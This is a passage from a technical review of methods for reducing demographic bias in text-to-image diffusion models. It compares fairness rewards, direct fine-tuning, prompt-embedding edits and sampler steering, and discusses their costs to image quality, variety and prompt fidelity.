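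Mannering and colleagues correct the score instead of the features. They estimate each face's attractiveness, $A$, and replace the score $S$ with $S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$. They choose the two constants so that the new score carries little information about attractiveness but stays close to the old one. On 9,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this lowered the correlation between HPSv3 and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The test scored finished images, so it doesn't show what images a generator trained on the corrected score would produce.

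### A clean reward leaves the old skew in place

A fairness reward can correct the mix a generator inherits from web data, whereas a preference reward cleaned of all bias at best leaves that mix unchanged. Cai and colleagues expected a neutral reward to reinforce the male skew of their video model, so they built the reward that favours women instead of training a neutral one. It did reduce the skew, but because it gives a fixed bonus to one group, it can push the model past balance and skew it towards women.

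A fairness reward such as Fair-GRPO's, from Chen and colleagues, adjusts to the current mix instead. A simple calculation shows how the two remedies combine. Suppose a model starts with 90% men, the KL penalty has a weight of 0.05, and the preference reward scores men 0.05 higher than women. The fairness reward is Fair-GRPO's formula with a weight of 0.1. Training with large batches, and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, then settles at these shares:

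| Reward | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Biased preference reward | 96% | 4% |
| Cleaned preference reward | 90% | 10% |
| Biased preference reward plus fairness reward | 65% | 35% |
| Cleaned preference reward plus fairness reward | 61% | 39% |

Cleaning prevents the shift from 90% to 96% but doesn't reduce the original 90%. The fairness reward corrects most of the skew even alongside a biased preference reward, though part of its effect only cancels that reward's bias. If the preference reward favored men more strongly, more of the skew would remain.

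A fairness reward based on the numbers of men and women doesn't change if a preference reward such as PickScore makes the women in a model's images younger or less dressed. Preventing those changes requires correcting the preference reward or adding a separate penalty for sexualised images.

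## Do methods without reinforcement learning work as well?

Several do, at least when the aim is to balance the images for a single prompt. Researchers have fine-tuned generators directly on a fairness loss, edited the numbers that represent the prompt, and steered the sampling process. Some of these methods need no training. They are harder to rank against fairness rewards because the studies below compare them with one another but not with a policy gradient.

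### A target for every face

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, developed the closest alternative to a fairness reward. Their method also generates a batch of images for a prompt and uses a classifier to estimate the probability that each face belongs to each group. It then assigns target groups to individual faces instead of scoring the batch, and it chooses those groups so that the batch would match the target mix with as little change as possible.

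Finding the smallest change is an optimal transport problem. Take a batch of $N$ images and draw $N$ group labels at random from the target mix. Let $p^{(i)}$ be the list of the classifier's probabilities for image $i$, and let each label $u$ be a list with a 1 for its group and 0 for the others. The method looks for the pairing $\sigma$ of images with labels that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert p^{(i)} - u^{(\sigma_i)} \rVert$$

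Because the labels are random, the method works out how often each image would get each label over many such draws. An image's most frequent label becomes its target $y_i$ if it comes up often enough, which meant at least 80% of the time in the gender experiment. The loss is then the classifier's cross-entropy for those targets:

$$L_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \text{ with a target}} \log p^{(i)}_{y_i}$$

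The batches in that experiment had 24 images. With two genders and an even target split, the ten faces that the classifier scores as most female get the target "woman", the ten it scores as most male get "man", and the four in between get no target. In a batch of 2 women and 22 men, the two women and the eight men scored as most female get the target "woman".

Shen and colleagues' loss can promote a group that is missing from the batch, which Fair-GRPO can't do. The loss sets the missing group as the target for some of the faces in the batch, and the classifier's gradient indicates which pixels to change.

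Changing faces in this way could easily change the rest of the picture. To prevent this, a frozen copy of the original model draws a second image from the same noise, and training penalises differences between the two, as measured by CLIP and DINO (an image network trained without captions). In the gender experiment, this penalty has a weight of 8 for images that already show the right group. For images that have to change, the weight is 1.6 outside the face and 0.32 on the face. Another penalty keeps each face close to the most similar one in a collection of real photographs.

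### Why the exact gradient fails

Training on this loss requires sending the gradient from the finished image back through the denoising steps. Shen and colleagues first tried the exact gradient on a simple task with one fixed target image, but the loss had not fallen after 1,000 iterations.

Each step's noise prediction $\epsilon^{(t)}$ affects the finished image $z_0$ directly. It also affects it indirectly, by changing the input to every later step. The exact gradient contains both effects:

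$$\frac{dz_0}{d\theta} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t B_t\, \frac{\partial \epsilon^{(t)}}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $A_t$ is the weight of the prediction in the finished image, and $B_t$ represents its indirect effects. $B_t$ is a product of one factor per later step, so it becomes huge and erratic for the first, noisiest steps, which then outweigh all the others.

Shen and colleagues simply drop both factors:

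$$\left(\frac{dz_0}{d\theta}\right)_{\text{adjusted}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial \epsilon^{(t)}}{\partial \theta}$$

This treats the noisy image at each step as given and weights all steps equally. The result is no longer the true gradient, but using it reduced the loss. The policy gradient also takes each noisy image as given and credits every step of a path equally.

### Results on 50 new occupations

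Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 others, using separately trained classifiers. They measured bias as the difference between two groups' shares, averaged over all pairs of groups. They used 60 images per prompt for gender, 80 for race and 160 for combinations of the two. The last row shows roughly what a balanced generator would score by chance with that many images.

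| Training | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gender only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Race only | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Both together | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Balanced generator | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

A gender bias of 0.67 means about 84% of one gender, and 0.16 means 58%. For race, if the other three groups were equally common, 0.42 would mean 88% in the largest group, and 0.09 would mean about 39%. These scores come from each prompt separately, so opposite skews can't cancel out, and much of the bias that remains after joint training could be due to chance.

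The race result is weaker than it looks, because the team merged white, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one class that their classifiers could recognise reliably. A model could fill that quarter of its images with only white people and still get a perfect score.

Correcting bias in one attribute can also worsen it in another. Training on race alone made the gender skew worse, and joint training on race and gender lowered the share of older people from 20% to 15%. Adding a 25% target for older people brought their share to 24.8% on average and left gender and race as balanced as before.

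The correction carried over less well to differently worded prompts. On 40 captions from web data, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", the jointly trained model's race bias was 0.30, compared with 0.39 for the original. Its gender bias was 0.32, well below the 0.51 of the best rival method. Onoda and colleagues later found the same sensitivity to wording in a model trained with a reward, so the problem doesn't seem to depend on the training rule. Training on more kinds of prompts helps. A model that Shen and colleagues trained on occupations, sports, personal descriptions and captions together had less bias on all four, though it seemed to draw more faces that blend male and female features.

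### Five learned tokens

The gender result depends little on which part of the model is trained. Fine-tuning the text encoder lowered the gender bias to 0.23, fine-tuning the U-Net (the denoising network) lowered it to 0.22, and fine-tuning both lowered it to 0.17. Shen and colleagues also froze the whole model and trained only five "soft tokens", which are lists of numbers placed before the prompt as if they were extra words. This lowered the bias to 0.24.

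A five-token prefix is tiny, and anyone who runs the model can leave it out to restore the original behaviour. Training still takes a lot of compute, though, because the gradient has to be backpropagated through the denoising steps.

Shen and colleagues recommend changing the text encoder or the prefix rather than the U-Net. When they trained the U-Net, skin texture got worse, and the classifier assigned the target gender to some faces that still looked like the other gender to a person. This is reward over-optimisation without reinforcement learning, because following the gradient can change pixels in ways that fool the classifier without changing the gender a person sees.

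### What direct fine-tuning needs

Direct fine-tuning and other methods that backpropagate through the sampler need a differentiable classifier and a lot of memory, unlike a policy gradient. Shen and colleagues fit Stable Diffusion 1.5 onto their processors by storing numbers at half precision, recomputing intermediate results instead of keeping them, and using a fast sampler with about 20 steps. Fitting a larger model would be harder.

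Training without reinforcement learning doesn't clearly take less compute either. Each of the gender, race and joint experiments took about 48 hours on eight A100 processors, or 384 processor-hours. Onoda and colleagues' reward training on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium took 19 to 23 hours on the faster H100. The models, prompts and goals differ too much to tell which approach is more efficient, but these figures give no reason to assume that reinforcement learning takes more compute.

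### Making the prompt neutral

Several methods edit the prompt's embedding, which takes less compute than reinforcement learning. CLIP links "doctor" more closely to men than to women, so one remedy is to remove that difference from the embedding.

*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula to reduce bias in the prompt's embedding. A language model rewrites the user's prompt for each group, and the differences between the resulting embeddings give the directions that separate the groups. The method then shrinks the part of the original embedding that lies along those directions. Removing that part completely would be fairest in this geometric sense but would change the meaning most, so the formula balances fairness against preserving the meaning. The method requires no training or labelled images.

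On Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 34 occupations and 100 images for each, the average parity distance for gender fell from 0.479 to 0.397, equivalent to a change in the gender split from 84:16 to about 78:22. On the five most skewed occupations, whose images people labelled by hand, the distance fell much more, from 0.586 to 0.288. The match between image and prompt, measured by CLIP on prompts that named a gender, dropped from 32.8 to 24.2. Two simpler projections reduced the skew about as much but lowered the CLIP score to about 20.

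A neutral embedding doesn't ensure a balanced set of images, because the denoising network then determines gender and has its own skew. Small changes to the set-up can also reverse the results. DebiasVL is an earlier method that projects group differences out of the embedding. Shen and colleagues trained it on their 1,000 occupations and applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.5. With the prompt "A photo of a …", it reduced the gender bias from 0.61 to 0.38. With "a photo of the face of a …, a person", it raised the bias from 0.67 to 0.98, so the images for nearly every occupation showed only one gender.

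*LightFair* fine-tunes the text encoder instead of applying a formula. For each occupation, such as doctor, the model generates images of men and women in that job, and training moves the occupation's embedding until it is equally far from the centres of the two sets. The method needs prompts that name the groups, but it doesn't need a classifier. To protect the layout of the picture, the sampler uses the original encoder for the first quarter of denoising and the fine-tuned one afterwards. Switching any later leaves the bias almost unchanged, because the earlier steps have already determined the person's gender.

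### Choosing a group for each image

A developer can also pick a group at random for each image and prompt the model to show that group. The mix of groups then depends on the random choice, and the model's skew matters only when the model doesn't follow the prompt.

*FairImagen* provides a comparison of this approach with neutral embeddings on Stable Diffusion 3. FairImagen itself projects group differences out of the embedding, then adds a random amount of one group's direction back, since a purely neutral embedding tends to produce androgynous people. The test covered 100 occupations with 12 images each. These are the Fairness Scores, where 1 means equal shares:

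| Method | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 0.193 |
| Adding a request such as "Please avoid gender bias" | 0.292 | 0.266 |
| *FairImagen* | 0.560 | 0.389 |
| Naming the groups evenly in the prompts | 0.732 | 0.444 |

With only 12 images per occupation, a generator that drew all groups with equal probability would average about 0.77 for gender and 0.70 for race. Naming the groups therefore comes close to a balanced generator for gender but not for race.

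The paper treats prompts that name the groups as an upper bound, because people wrote them by hand in its tests. But it also cites work in which a language model detects and rewrites biased prompts automatically, so a developer who controls the prompts could use this method in practice. Deciding when to use it is harder. For the prompt "a middle ages blacksmith", naming the groups produced women, while FairImagen produced mostly men.

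Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Embedding Arithmetic*, make the same random choice with numbers instead of words. They subtract the embedding of "doctor" from that of "Black doctor", do the same for nine other occupations and average the differences. The result is a direction $v$ that stands for the group. They store 14 of these directions, covering two genders, four races and all eight combinations. For each image, the system draws one at random and adds it to the prompt's embedding $e$:

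$$e' = e + \alpha v$$

The strength $\alpha$ is adjustable, and setting it to zero turns the method off. The main test used $\alpha = 1.25$. Above about 3, the pictures began to lose the occupation they were meant to show.

The paper compares the method with DebiasVL and with Concept Algebra, which removes group differences during denoising, on images of firefighters, mechanics, flight attendants and nurses. It describes all four occupations as new to the method, but mechanics are on its list of the ten occupations used to derive the directions. The table gives normalised entropy, where 1 means equal shares, averaged over the four occupations with 100 images each.

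| Method | FLUX.1-dev, gender | FLUX.1-dev, race | SD 3.5 Large, gender | SD 3.5 Large, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| DebiasVL | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Concept Algebra | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Sambandham and Schön | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The gain is large, and occupations such as firefighter and nurse remained about as recognisable in the pictures as before. The directions were built without a classifier, so the generator could not learn a classifier's mistakes. Some stereotypes persisted. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large originally drew flight attendants of only one gender, and even with the added directions the split was about 88:12.

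MultiMaxPO mostly failed to achieve balance within each occupation. Onoda and colleagues also used FLUX.1-dev, but with different occupations and five racial groups instead of four, so the two sets of results can't show which method is better.

Adding one direction to the whole prompt has a drawback when the picture contains several people. Sambandham and Schön warn that a request for "a team of doctors" could produce a team from a single group. The images would then be balanced as a set, even though each one showed no variety.

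### Steering the sampler

Sampling-time methods intervene while the image forms and leave the weights and the prompt unchanged. Friedrich and colleagues' Fair Diffusion checks the prompt against a list of occupations and, if it finds one, steers the image towards a randomly chosen group. Shen and colleagues point out that this method can't help with occupations that aren't on the list.

Balancing Act, a 2024 method, uses a small extra network to predict the mix of groups in a batch from the U-Net's internal activations during denoising. The sampler then adjusts the activations to bring the prediction closer to the target mix. Training the network requires examples of each group.

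Korada, Lolla and Biswas (2025), in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, do not use the examples. For a given prompt, they generate 2,000 images and train a small network to translate the U-Net's activations into CLIP's image features. They then cluster the features and split large clusters again. When the model generates new images, the sampler adjusts the activations slightly so that the clusters appear about equally often, with less weight on the finer ones.

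The clusters don't necessarily correspond to demographic groups. In the paper's analysis, gender separated well, but race and age were entangled with it. However, the method can find skews that nobody thought to list, for instance in prompts about bags or peaceful scenery. It needs two thousand images per prompt, which is a lot for a user who wants four pictures. It also works only on models with a U-Net, which excludes Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX because they use transformers.

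Steering a batch towards a mix also makes little sense when the batch is a single image, since one face can match a 50:50 gender target only by looking half male and half female. A model balanced through training doesn't have this problem, because each image is an independent draw from a balanced distribution.

### One comparison on the same model and prompts

*LightFair* contains the broadest comparison, with 15 baselines on Stable Diffusion 1.5, including the original model. The prompts were for a "Photo portrait" of a doctor, a CEO, a taxi driver, a nurse, an artist or a teacher, with 100 images for each. The bias measure is the one Shen and colleagues used, here with three racial groups. The times are in seconds per training iteration and per denoising step.

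| Method | Gender bias | Race bias | Training iteration | Denoising step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.54 | – | – |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.79 | 0.50 | none | 0.118 |
| Balancing Act | 0.41 | 0.34 | 3.0 | 0.138 |
| Shen and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.20 | 14.4 | 0.070 |
| *LightFair* | 0.30 | 0.18 | 2.4 | 0.063 |

LightFair performs best, and direct fine-tuning is close behind on race. Both add almost no time per image, while the two sampling-time methods roughly double it. The training times are per iteration, not totals.

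LightFair's developers ran all these tests, which covered only six occupations. LightFair trains on images of the occupation it is correcting, and even the test with freely worded prompts used the same six. In that test, the gender bias fell only from 0.61 to 0.48. Shen and colleagues used a harder test, with 50 occupations that their model had not seen in training. LightFair also had little effect on a version of Stable Diffusion that uses a transformer instead of the U-Net, where the gender bias fell from 0.33 to 0.29.

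Fair Diffusion's poor result is hard to reconcile with the success of named groups on Stable Diffusion 3, since both methods choose a group for each image. The *LightFair* paper suggests that Fair Diffusion may overcorrect and replace one skew with another. The model and steering strength also differ, so the result is stronger evidence against this implementation than against choosing a group for each image.

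The methods can work together. Adding LightFair's text encoder to the model fine-tuned with Shen and colleagues' method lowered the gender bias from 0.38 to 0.23, a lower bias than either method achieved alone.

None of these baselines uses reinforcement learning. The earlier experiments that compared a policy gradient with a simpler method on the same model found at most a small advantage for the policy gradient. He and colleagues' weak version did worse than their counting rule, and Pinterest's was only slightly fairer on occupations than training on the best samples.

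### What each approach costs

| Approach | Preparation | Labels | Extra time per image | How to switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness reward | training | any classifier | none | remove the LoRA adapter, if there is one |
| Shen and colleagues | training, 384 A100-hours | differentiable classifier | almost none | remove the adapter or the prefix |
| *LightFair* | training for each occupation | group names | almost none | remove the adapter |
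| *FairImagen* | one projection | prompts labelled by group | very little | skip the projection |
| Sambandham and Schön | 14 stored directions | group names | very little | set the strength to zero |
| Lian and colleagues | none | group names | a language model rewrites each prompt | use the original embedding |
| Balancing Act | training a small network | examples of each group | about double | stop the steering |
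| Korada and colleagues | 2,000 images per prompt | none | a gradient at each steered step | stop the steering |

Whether a user can switch the correction off depends mostly on who runs the model. On a hosted service, only the company can do so, unless it offers users a setting. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave out an adapter, a prefix or a change to the embedding. If full fine-tuning has built the correction into the weights, the user needs a copy of the original model to avoid it.

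Choosing a group for each image is the sensible first method for a service that already processes its users' prompts. It needs almost no extra resources, works for each prompt separately, and lets a developer change the target mix in a minute. However, the service must recognise prompts where choosing a group would be wrong, and pictures with several people need a better method.

A reward makes more sense when the correction has to be in the model's weights, because a developer who publishes a model can't make its users run extra software. Direct fine-tuning also puts the correction in the weights, and the evidence for it is at least as strong when the developer has a good differentiable classifier and enough memory. A reward has the advantage when the judgement comes from a source with no usable gradient, such as a panel of people or a vision-language model's answers.

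A fairness reward makes the most sense when a developer is already training the model with GRPO on human preference. That training already does the computationally heavy work of generating and scoring groups of images, so adding a fairness term mostly means running one more classifier on them. The fairness term also acts while the preference reward may be making the skew worse, whereas a correction made before this training could wear off.

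## What does a fairness reward cost in quality, variety and obedience to the prompt?

A fairness reward is meant to change a model's output, so a change counts as damage only if better balance doesn't require it. Recent fairness rewards do little damage by the scores researchers usually report. But those scores can miss some of the most likely damage, such as drawing every member of a group with nearly the same face, and few people have checked the images by eye.

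### The smallest possible change

An ideal correction would change only how often each group appears. The model would still draw the same variety of women and the same variety of men, just in different proportions. The KL divergence from the original model separates this change from any other. Let $q_g$ be group $g$'s share of the original model's images, and $q(x \mid g)$ the probability of a particular image among those of that group. If every image shows exactly one group, the original model draws image $x$ with probability $q_g\,q(x \mid g)$ and the corrected model with probability $p_g\,p(x \mid g)$. Taking the logarithm of the ratio and averaging over the corrected model's images gives

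$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_g p_g \log\frac{p_g}{q_g} + \sum_g p_g\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid g)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid g)\big)$$

The first sum depends only on the groups' shares. The second measures how far the images within each group have drifted. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the model draws each group exactly as before. The first sum is therefore the minimum cost of the new mix. For a move from 90/10 to 50/50 it is

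$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1} = -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51$$

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Every image of the rarer group becomes five times as likely, and every image of the other group five-ninths as likely. The cost rises steeply with the original skew:

| Original split | Minimum KL to reach 50/50 (nats) | Images that must show the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.09 | 20% |
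| 90/10 | 0.51 | 40% |
| 99/1 | 1.61 | 49% |

The usual KL penalty penalizes the correction itself at the same rate as the drift. With a weight of 0.05, an ideal move from 90/10 to 50/50 lowers the reward by about 0.026. In practice the penalty can be larger, because training adds up the distances at each denoising step, and that total can exceed the distance between the finished images.

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned different parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with their gender loss, then compared pairs of images that the original and fine-tuned models generated from the same starting noise. They measured similarity with two networks, CLIP and DINO. A similarity of 1 means that the network detects no difference between the images.

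| Part trained | Gender bias (0.67 before) | CLIP similarity | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-token prefix | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| U-Net | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Text encoder and U-Net | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The first three reduce the bias about equally, but the prefix changes the pictures far more than the U-Net does. Lowering the bias to about 0.22 requires roughly a fifth of the images to show the other gender, so much of the change from training the prefix was probably unnecessary. The U-Net looks close to ideal by this measure, but it also fooled the gender classifier. A very high similarity can mean that the person in the image hasn't really changed, or that the method has corrected little of the bias. Concept Algebra, which removes group differences during denoising, had a CLIP similarity of 0.84 but left the gender bias at 0.47.

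### How the quality scores can mislead

The CLIP-Score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP turns both into lists of numbers, $f(x)$ and $f(c)$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{CLIP-Score} = \frac{f(x)\cdot f(c)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert f(c)\rVert}$$

CLIP's own associations affect the result. *Bias Begets Bias* found that CLIP scored photos of male medical professionals 0.02 higher than photos of female ones as matches for the word "doctor". A model that moves from 90% to 50% male doctors would lose 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 in CLIP score, even if every picture were equally good. That loss is larger than the 0.003 gain Chen and colleagues report for Fair-GRPO, their counting reward, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

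PickScore uses the same formula with a version of CLIP trained on people's choices between images. It tends to be higher for attractive and young faces, so a fairness-trained model could raise it by making people younger. PickScore rose from 0.784 to 0.793 with Onoda and colleagues' method, MultiMaxPO, but they didn't measure age or attractiveness, so the cause is unclear. The drop in ImageReward in Pinterest's skin-tone experiment is ambiguous for the same reason.

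The aesthetic score predicts how people would rate a picture's beauty and ignores the prompt, so it can rise even when pictures match the prompt less well. In a comparison by Onoda and colleagues, Weak Guidance, a method that steers the sampler, raised the Fairness Score for race from 0.494 to 0.738 and the aesthetic score from 5.42 to 5.51. But the match with the prompt fell from 0.222 to 0.156, and PickScore fell from 0.784 to 0.733. They had chosen the setting with the best Fairness Score, so a milder one might have done less damage.

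FID compares a whole set of generated images with a reference set of real ones. A network called Inception extracts features from every image, and FID compares their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. The mix of people in the reference set affects the result. Suppose there is only one feature, which is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and all the pictures are perfectly realistic:

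| Generated images | FID against photos with 80% men | FID against photos with 50% men |
|---|---|---|
| 90% men | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 50% men | 0.40 | 0 |

A model looks more realistic when its demographic mix is closer to that of the reference images, so the balanced set that Chen and colleagues used favours a balanced model. Fair-GRPO lowered the FID of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 165 to 135, but Unified Concept Editing, which edits the layers that connect the prompt to the image, lowered it to 142 without improving the study's fairness index. A model can therefore achieve about three-quarters of that drop without becoming more balanced, so FID is a poor guide to what Fair-GRPO changed.

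### Holding the model in place

There is little evidence on how much a KL penalty protects quality. In the one run that Onoda and colleagues trained without it, the balance improved slightly and quality barely changed. PickScore stayed the same, the aesthetic score went from 5.54 to 5.56, and the match with the prompt went from 0.225 to 0.224.

In the Flow-GRPO experiments, by contrast, dropping the penalty badly damaged image quality. One likely reason for the difference is that Onoda and colleagues stopped training after 360 steps, whereas the Flow-GRPO experiments ran for thousands. Onoda and colleagues also used very small updates and trained only a LoRA adapter. Their result is therefore weak evidence that a developer who trains for longer could do without the penalty.

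Pinterest's alternative was to mix in some of the original pretraining loss. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model without it for the same number of steps and compared portraits of "a PR person" generated from the same noise. Without the loss, the portraits were grainy and less realistic. The comparison includes only example images, with no quality scores or parity distance, so it doesn't show how much the pretraining loss reduces balance.

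Shen and colleagues use a more selective image penalty. It allows larger changes to images that need a different person, especially on the face, so it comes closer to penalizing only drift. They compared six images for each of 19 prompts written by real users and found that fine-tuning still sometimes made images less natural. One face had an unnatural texture, and some cartoons became noisier. These are the lead author's impressions, and the original model also produced some unnatural images.

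Training directly on a balanced collection of faces seems to lower image quality more than training with a fairness reward. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on their face dataset, the aesthetic score fell from 5.79 to 5.34, whereas with Fair-GRPO it fell only to 5.76. The fairness index also rose less, to 0.619 instead of 0.677. The lower aesthetic score may partly reflect the plain face photographs in the dataset.

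### When the prompt names a group

A model trained to draw more women as engineers should still draw a man when the user asks for "a male engineer". Fairness training could weaken this obedience because it changes weights that the model uses for all prompts. The KL penalty offers limited protection, since training computes it only on the training prompts. If none of those prompts names a group, nothing directly penalises a change in how the model responds to prompts that do. A pretraining loss may protect better, because many web captions state the person's gender.

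The clearest evidence of such harm comes from a method that edits the prompt's embedding. Lian and colleagues point out that removing gender information hurts when the user has asked for a gender. Suppose the embedding has length 1 and the part that lies along the gender direction has length $a$. Removing that part and rescaling the rest leaves a cosine similarity to the original of

$$\sqrt{1-a^2}$$

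If $a$ is 0.1 for "a doctor", the similarity is 0.995, and the prompt loses hardly any meaning. If $a$ is 0.4 for "a male doctor", the similarity drops to 0.917. The paper's own formula keeps some of the gender component, but the match between image and prompt still fell by about a quarter on prompts that named a gender.

Fine-tuned models have had much weaker tests. Shen and colleagues generated 36 images for "A beautiful painting of woman by Mandy Jurgens" with a model fine-tuned to balance gender and race. It still drew women, and more of them were Asian than with the original model, but not more were Black or Indian. A few of their other prompts mentioned men or boys, such as "a dwarf man wearing horns", and the lead author judged that the images still matched. The model seemed to get worse at drawing the rapper Snoop Dogg, which is also a failure to follow the prompt.

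The evidence on fairness rewards covers only prompts without people. Onoda and colleagues generated 640 images from 80 prompts about objects, animals, landscapes and similar subjects to check whether MultiMaxPO would add people. People appeared in 1.6% of the images, compared with 2.2% before training, and the quality scores didn't fall. Chen and colleagues compared images of five everyday scenes, such as a café and a subway, and found no obvious damage.

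Neither team reports what happens when the prompt asks for the group that dominated the images before training, so the risk that a fairness reward overcorrects is plausible but unmeasured. Onoda and colleagues could easily test this by adding "white" or "male" to their 200 occupation prompts and counting how often each model's images match the prompt before and after training.

### Variety within a group

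A balanced model could still draw all its women with one face and all its men with another. An ordinary measure of variety might not detect this, because balancing the groups also adds variety. The entropy of a model's images is the entropy of the group shares plus the average entropy within the groups. Moving from a 90/10 split to 50/50 raises the first term by 0.37 nats, so if both groups were equally varied, each could lose 0.37 nats without lowering the total. For a group with 100 equally common faces, that would be like losing 31 of them.

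A reward that only counts group labels, such as Fair-GRPO's, doesn't distinguish between images of the same group. It gives no incentive to preserve or reduce variety within a group, though that variety can still shrink by chance during GRPO training. MultiMaxPO's reward works against this variety because it uses the classifier's probabilities. Suppose two images show Black people, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60 for that group. If no other image in the set scores above 0.60, the first gets a credit of 0.35 for the group and the second gets nothing. Training therefore favours the faces the classifier rates as most typical of a group.

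What counts as typical of a group depends on the classifier's descriptions. Onoda and colleagues use CLIP with six to eight phrases for each racial group, including "a portrait of a dark-skinned Black person" for Black people and "a photo of a light-skinned European person" for white people. The reward could therefore discourage images of light-skinned Black people.

Some of the results are consistent with this concern but don't confirm it. After MultiMaxPO training, agreement on race between pairs of evaluators rose from a kappa of 0.37–0.45 to 0.49–0.56, and the share of images in which the detector found no face fell from 4.4% to 1.4%. The model may be drawing clearer faces and groups that are easier to recognise, or it may be drawing more stereotyped ones. Measuring how much the faces within each group differ before and after training could show which.

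The spread of ages in the images is a partial measure of variety. Fair-GRPO rewards a balance of age groups, yet age variety on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fell for five of the nine loaded words in Chen and colleagues' test. For "professional", the normalised entropy dropped from 0.46 to 0.31. If only two age groups appeared, the split would have gone from about 80:20 to 90:10. Shen and colleagues also saw the share of older people fall when they balanced only race and gender. These figures pool all the images, so they can't show whether some groups lost more age variety than others.

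### Fooling the classifier

A fairness reward depends on what a classifier detects, so a generator can raise the reward without producing the intended variety of people. For example, it could give faces a texture that the classifier associates with women, even though people still see those faces as men.

After Shen and colleagues trained the U-Net, their lead author found mislabelled faces by eye. The U-Net still scored as well as the text encoder when the team measured bias with a separately trained classifier. A second classifier may therefore make the same mistakes, particularly if it learned from similar photographs.

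Policy gradients may be less prone to this, because they use only a score for each finished image and no gradient from the classifier. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this difference explains why backpropagation over-optimised their preference reward more. They didn't test the idea with the skin-tone reward.

Chen and colleagues concluded that Fair-GRPO had avoided reward hacking, but they used their classifier, SpaFreq, for both the reward and the test labels. SpaFreq also gives extra weight to edges and fine texture, which a generator might be able to change without a person noticing.

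Onoda and colleagues ran a much better check with two evaluators that had no part in training. These are the Fairness Scores for race on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| Evaluator | Before | After MultiMaxPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (supplied the reward) | 0.423 | 0.659 | 0.236 |
| FairFace | 0.494 | 0.771 | 0.277 |
| Vision-language model | 0.286 | 0.644 | 0.358 |

CLIP's score rose least. It should have risen most if the generator had mainly learned CLIP's mistakes, so most of the improvement is probably real. The training setup may have helped too, because CLIP scored rough images made in 10 denoising steps, while the final test used 28. A trick that relied on flaws in the rough images might not have worked in the final test.

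The signs of over-optimisation with larger sets of images are less certain. The vision-language model's and FairFace's scores fell slightly, while CLIP's kept rising. These are single runs, and both drops are small enough to be due to chance. But a developer who had only CLIP's score would have chosen the larger sets for no real benefit.

### Have people confirmed the gains?

Human evidence for fairness rewards is scarce. Zhang and colleagues showed hired raters two sets of six images, made by different models from the same prompt, and asked which set had the more diverse skin tones. They reported the results in a chart but gave no win rate in the text. Even a clear win would show only that one set looked more varied, not that either was balanced. The raters also didn't judge whether the skin-tone reward had made the pictures worse. The paper's headline figure, that people preferred its images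 80.3% of the time, comes from training for human preference.

The 2026 methods have no comparable human test of their corrected images. Chen and colleagues had people check the labels of 518 images, but those images came from uncorrected generators and were used to test the classifier. Onoda and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work. The best human confirmation of a gain in balance comes from Lian and colleagues, who had people label images of five highly skewed occupations and found that the parity distance for gender had halved. But their method edits the prompt's embedding and uses no reward.

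## Which biases does counting people miss?

If a fairness reward made exactly half of a model's firefighters women, every score based on group shares would be perfect, even if the model drew the men fighting fires and the women posing for the camera. Those scores also wouldn't change if everyone in the pictures were slim, non-disabled and standing outside an American house.

### Men work and women pose

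Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) distinguish representational bias, where some groups appear too rarely, from presentational bias, where they appear in stereotyped ways. When a prompt names the gender, only presentational bias can be measured. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, call this depiction bias. They gave four generators pairs of prompts such as "A realistic photograph of a woman working as a firefighter" and the same sentence with "man". Both images in a pair started from the same noise, so any difference between them came from the gender word. The prompts covered 20 occupations, from electricians (2.9% women in the US) to hairdressers (92.1%).

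To avoid deciding in advance which differences to look for, the team had a vision-language model describe each image under eight headings, such as activity, gaze and objects, and told it never to mention gender. The team grouped the resulting phrases into 533 to 599 concepts per generator, and the model then checked every image for each concept. The team didn't count beards, make-up or hair length as bias, because they show the gender the user asked for.

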